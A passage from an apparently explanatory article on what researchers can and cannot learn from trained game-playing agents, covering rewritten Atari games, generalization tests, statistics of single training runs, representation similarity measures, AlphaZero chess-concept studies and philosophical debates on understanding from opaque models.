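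The new versions are close but not exact copies. Delfosse and colleagues had language models compare the code with the original manuals, and people then played both versions side by side. PPO learns the rewritten games at a similar pace and finds some of the same shortcuts. Yet a trained agent can't simply move from the original to the copy, because small differences in timing and randomness that a person would hardly notice are enough to disrupt its play.

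Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and then ran them on changed versions without further training. The agents scored lower on most of these versions, including some that made the game easier, and improved on only a few. In several games, redrawing the same objects was enough to make pixel agents fail. These results extend the HackAtari findings to changes that memory editing can't produce, although they cover only one learning algorithm.

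The rewritten games run thousands at a time on a graphics card, which makes such experiments much faster. Training for 100 million steps, or about 77 days of play at the console's speed, takes 32 minutes on average from pixels and 8 minutes from objects. Training from objects is faster partly because about four times as many games fit on the card when the program doesn't have to draw them.

At this speed, researchers could also vary colours, positions and rules during training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin's position. Delfosse and colleagues suggest this but don't report results. Randomizing the coin's position worked in CoinRun because someone already suspected that the agent was ignoring the coin, but varying the colours in Pong will not stop an agent from following the other paddle. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy,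 so a lower score after such a change is not a failure to generalize.

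## What general conclusions can be drawn from a trained agent?

People study a trained agent to learn about the agent, the training method that produced it, or the game it plays. An experiment can give strong evidence about one of these and almost none about the others. The OpenAI team ran its edited CoinRun network on 10,000 levels, which showed quite well how that network detected buzzsaws. The experiment could not show how often PPO produces such a detector, and it did not help anyone play CoinRun better.

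| Subject | Example of a conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One network | This Pong agent follows the other paddle | Changes to the game or the network that rule out other explanations |
| A training method | PPO usually produces Pong agents that follow the other paddle | Many separate training runs, and runs of other methods for comparison |
| The task | Following the ball is enough to win at Pong | A trial of the rule itself, in every version of the game it is meant to cover |

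### Why one dissected network is a sample of one

Training starts from random weights, and the agent's random actions affect what it sees next, so two runs of the same program can end with different networks. Researchers who test one network on more levels learn more about that network, but not about how the next run will turn out.

Suppose a method produces a ball detector in a share p of its runs. If researchers dissect n networks, the chance that all of them contain the detector is pⁿ. With the usual 95% confidence, finding it in all n rules out only those values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.05, which leaves

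p ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

For one network, this gives p ≥ 0.05, so the method might produce the detector in only one run out of twenty. The lower limit rises to 0.37 with three networks and 0.74 with ten. To conclude that at least 90% of runs produce the detector, researchers would have to find it in all of 29 networks.

The calculation assumes that researchers picked the networks at random, but they may prefer to dissect the run with the best score. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing among random starts can bias results. Even the scores vary a good deal between runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms.

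Samples are small because training agents takes a lot of computing time. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) used three runs for each condition, which still required 81 Atari experiments and about 1,600 hours on graphics cards. The paper acknowledges that more runs would be better.

### What the Atari Zoo compared

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) made runs easier to compare by releasing a collection of trained agents covering seven algorithms and 55 games, with at least three runs of each. Five of the algorithms, including DQN, adjust their weights with gradients. The other two are evolutionary algorithms, which change the weights at random and build on the changes that raise the score. All seven use the convolution layers of the 2015 DQN, so differences in those layers come from training.

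The gradient methods put larger first-layer weights on the newest of the four frames than on the older ones, but the evolutionary methods did not. The evolutionary methods' filters also looked less regular, even in games where the two groups scored about the same. These conclusions about training methods rest on several runs in each of many games.

Such and colleagues also trained an image classifier to tell from a single frame which algorithm was playing. Its average F1 score ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five other games. But the test frames seem to have come from the same runs as the training frames, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize individual runs.

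In Seaquest, all three runs of each of three algorithms ended with the same poor strategy. The submarine dived to the bottom and shot fish until its oxygen ran out, although surfacing was worthwhile. Two of the algorithms were evolutionary, and the third, A2C, trains a policy directly with gradients. Agents that learned action values played better. Agreement between runs shows what training tends to find, which can be a poor strategy.

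The collection provides less evidence on whether runs share individual features. In one agent, a unit in the third layer tracked the submarine. In another, a filter responded to blinking objects, such as the oxygen meter when it was nearly empty. Such and colleagues did not count how many other runs contained the same detectors. For Pong, images generated to activate units in DQN and one of its descendants looked similar. Both had vertical lines and small dots that resemble paddles and balls, but the researchers say this needs further study.

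### Do separate runs learn the same features?

Unit 7 in one network has no reason to match unit 7 in another, so researchers usually compare whole layers. They show both networks the same screens and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each screen and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, they can compute a common measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

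CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both networks arrange the screens in the same way, even if their individual units differ. If each network has only one unit, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two units.

One Pong network might have a unit for the height of the ball, and another might have a unit for the height of the opponent's paddle. In Delfosse and colleagues' recordings of ordinary play, these heights had a correlation of 0.996, so CKA would be 0.996² ≈ 0.99. The networks would look almost identical, although only the one that tracks the ball would keep working against the lazy opponent. A comparison of features therefore needs screens on which the possible features differ.

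High similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Models with similar architectures process their input in similar ways before they have learned anything. A comparison of Atari agents would also need to test untrained networks, since most agents share DQN's convolution layers.

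*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how neural networks in general tend to form more similar representations as they become larger and better, but adds that the extent of this trend is not fully known and depends on how similarity is measured. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied whether this happens in models that predict the effects of actions.

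The evidence on reinforcement learning agents is thin, but it suggests that how far conclusions from one trained agent apply to others varies. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the agreement between agents trained from different random starts can depend on the policies they learned. That makes sense, because an agent that never surfaces in Seaquest sees few screens on which a detector for the surface would help. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances* compares PPO, DQN and a relative of DQN, and concludes that the learning objective affects which differences between situations a network comes to ignore.

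Even if all runs agreed, a conclusion about the world would need a further argument. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that people change the meaning of "representation" when they cite similar activations as evidence for a claim about reality. The Seaquest agents are a simple example of how that inference can fail.

### From weights to "stay under the ball"

The 2013 DQN for Breakout has 677,172 parameters, which determine the value it estimates for every action on every possible screen. A person might sum up much of a good Breakout policy as "stay under the ball", but nobody can find that rule by reading the parameters.

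General conclusions are hard to draw from a trained agent partly because very different parameters can produce the same policy. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections moves about 5,000 parameters but changes no action. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves every action the same. The size of a single parameter therefore means little by itself. The policy also selects an action for each screen without showing which differences between screens matter.

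Stating a general rule for the agent's behavior first requires a vocabulary. The network's inputs don't include "ball", "paddle" or "under", so a person has to define them, for example using the horizontal positions x_ball and x_paddle. The rule might then be to move right if x_ball − x_paddle is more than 4 pixels, move left if it is less than −4, and otherwise stay.

Researchers also need to test the rule, and the right test depends on what the rule is supposed to describe. They can check whether it describes the agent by comparing the moves it prescribes with the agent's, including on screens where they have moved only the ball. They can check whether it is true of Breakout by writing a short program that follows the rule and seeing how well it plays. A rule can pass one test and fail the other. "Keep level with the other paddle" describes some Pong agents well but is bad advice against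 an opponent that stands still. Conversely, Bastani and colleagues' decision trees win at Pong but may not describe the network they were trained to copy.

Finally, the rule should come with a statement of when it holds. In Breakout, the paddle has to be under the ball only when the ball comes down, and if the ball is going to bounce off a side wall, the paddle may be better placed on the other side. Altered games like those in HackAtari help find these limits.

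Liang and colleagues concluded that relative positions and recent movement are valuable. They stated this clearly and tested it carefully, and it applies across about fifty games. Taufeeque and colleagues also used clear terms and careful tests in their account of the Sokoban network, but it explains how one network plans rather than how to solve Sokoban.

The idea of staying under the ball in Breakout may come from studying a trained network. But once a program that follows this rule has played the game successfully, the network is no longer needed as evidence that the rule works.

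### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that people can get general knowledge out of a trained network comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They already had a vocabulary, because the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 contains hand-written functions for ideas such as king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, then trained a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in training. Most probes learned from about 100,000 positions from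 human games, and the researchers tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a numerical value, they used the score

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

For many concepts, the score was low when the probe was applied to the board itself or to an untrained network, but it rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In an earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes for some other concepts failed, especially those about pawns. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, like probes in general, do not show what causes AlphaZero's moves.

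They then tried to predict the network's expected result from piece counts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b)

Each d is one side's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. If the weight for rooks is five times the weight for pawns, the network values a rook at about five pawns on average. After 128,000 training steps, the weights came close to the piece values that beginners learn. The result held across three training runs.

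A network with more than 20 million weights yielded a short general statement about the values of chess pieces. The statement has a vocabulary, can be tested on new positions, and applies to averages over positions from human games, but it confirms what chess players already knew.

Other features of AlphaZero's play differed between runs. The table shows how four fully trained networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, before any search.

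| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Someone who studied only the first run might have concluded that AlphaZero had refuted the knight move. Human experts consider the two replies about equally good. The disagreement between runs is mild evidence for that view, and McGrath and colleagues interpret it as support.

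### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

To look for knowledge that people did not already have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, needed a method that did not start from human labels. They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then worked as follows:

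1. From AlphaZero's search, they take the continuation it chose and several worse ones, and record the network's activations along each.
2. They look for a direction v on which the chosen continuation scores at least as high as the worse ones at every step. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and worse lines, the condition is v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻. Among the directions that satisfy it, they take the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, so that it uses few units. This direction is a candidate concept.
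3. They find other positions where the same direction separates good continuations from bad ones. These serve as examples of the concept.
4. They train an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They keep concepts that help it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games do.
5. They try to rebuild the direction from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently give the better match.

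Selecting for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in a study. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same ones. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

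| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, a net gain of 11 puzzles spread across the concepts in this way implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The improvement is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

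The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues mention that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested the second possibility. The researchers did make that comparison for the computer student, and they call the human study a proof of concept.

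One puzzle gives an idea of what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking a pawn move to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for less valuable pieces, which leaves White better if the black pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't there. Anyone can check this conclusion about chess by removing the pawn and analysing the position again.

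The general concept behind the puzzle is harder to state, because the method produces examples rather than descriptions. Schut and colleagues admit that their own summary may miss much of the idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 correct answers out of 4 to 2. People can apparently learn something general from a network even when no one can put it into a sentence like "stay under the ball".

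### Board positions instead of pixels

AlphaZero's input contains object-level features that people designed, rather than pixels. It is an 8 by 8 grid with 119 numbers per square. Twelve of them mark which kind of piece is on the square now, and most of the others repeat this for earlier positions or record facts such as the right to castle. AlphaZero therefore never had to learn that a certain group of pixels is a knight, or that a knight on another square is the same kind of thing.

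The chess studies are therefore evidence about the step from objects to concepts, but they do not show whether people could learn as much from a network that also had to find its objects. They do suggest that people can learn from a large network trained without human examples. They also show that understanding an agent can take years of research even when its input is readable.

Chess had other advantages. Players have named and debated its concepts for centuries, Stockfish's programmers had already coded many of them, and some experts could learn from examples alone. Seaquest has no comparable set of concepts, so Zahavy and colleagues had to write their own features before they could interpret DQN's clusters.

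Parts of the method might still transfer to Atari. Researchers can save a game in the emulator and play several continuations from the same moment, which could replace AlphaZero's search as a source of better and worse sequences of play. OCAtari could supply labels for probes. Researchers could then show people examples of a concept and measure whether they play better, but this would only work if the agent had learned something about the game that good players don't know.

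### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman described two ways of learning from data in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). In the first, a statistician assumes a simple formula for how nature produces the data, estimates its coefficients and draws conclusions from them. In the second, the statistician treats that process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on the first, because the coefficients of a formula that fits badly describe the formula and not nature. He preferred to build an accurate model, however complicated, and then extract information from it, for example by scrambling one input and measuring how much less accurate the predictions become.

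This is good advice for the early Atari agents. The Basic agent's weights are easy to describe, but it loses at Pong by about 19 points, so we can learn little from them about playing well. DQN wins at Pong, and a researcher can scramble its view of an object to see whether the score falls.

The advice doesn't settle which of two winning Pong agents to draw general conclusions from when one follows the ball and the other follows the opponent's paddle. Breiman called this difficulty the Rashomon effect, and Rudin's Rashomon set is named after it. Scrambling the paddle's position would show only that the second agent needs it.

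In a published reply, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data. For such predictions, accuracy on cases similar to the data is not enough. The lazy opponent in Pong is a small example, and the pixel agents that had scored best in ordinary play were still vulnerable to it.

### Sullivan on opacity and evidence

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's complexity. Sullivan contrasts two opaque networks, one that recognizes skin cancer and one that is supposed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's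 appearance is related to cancer, so the first network can add to their understanding. The second has no comparable support and may be responding to grooming or the style of the photograph.

An Atari agent seems at first to be a counterexample to Sullivan's view. It trained on the game it is about, so the link could hardly be closer, yet nobody learns how to play from its weights. Sullivan could answer that a high score is the wrong kind of link. People lack evidence that the cues the agent uses are the ones that matter in the game. They can collect it without looking inside the network, by hiding the opponent or stopping the cars, and researchers have learned a good deal about opaque agents from such experiments.

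Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that people must also understand the model to explain why something happens. In Pong, hiding the opponent shows that an agent depends on the other paddle, but not what rule connects the paddle's position to the agent's moves. Opacity also made this evidence harder to collect, since researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent from reading a SCoBot's decision tree.

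Michael Tamir and Elay Shech argue in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2022) that studying a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the subject. They also say that the link between a model and its subject can fail in two ways, because people lack evidence about the world or because they do not know what the model represents. In Pong, we know that the ball decides who scores, but not whether a given unit in the network stands for the ball or for the paddle that follows it. More knowledge of Pong will not resolve that.
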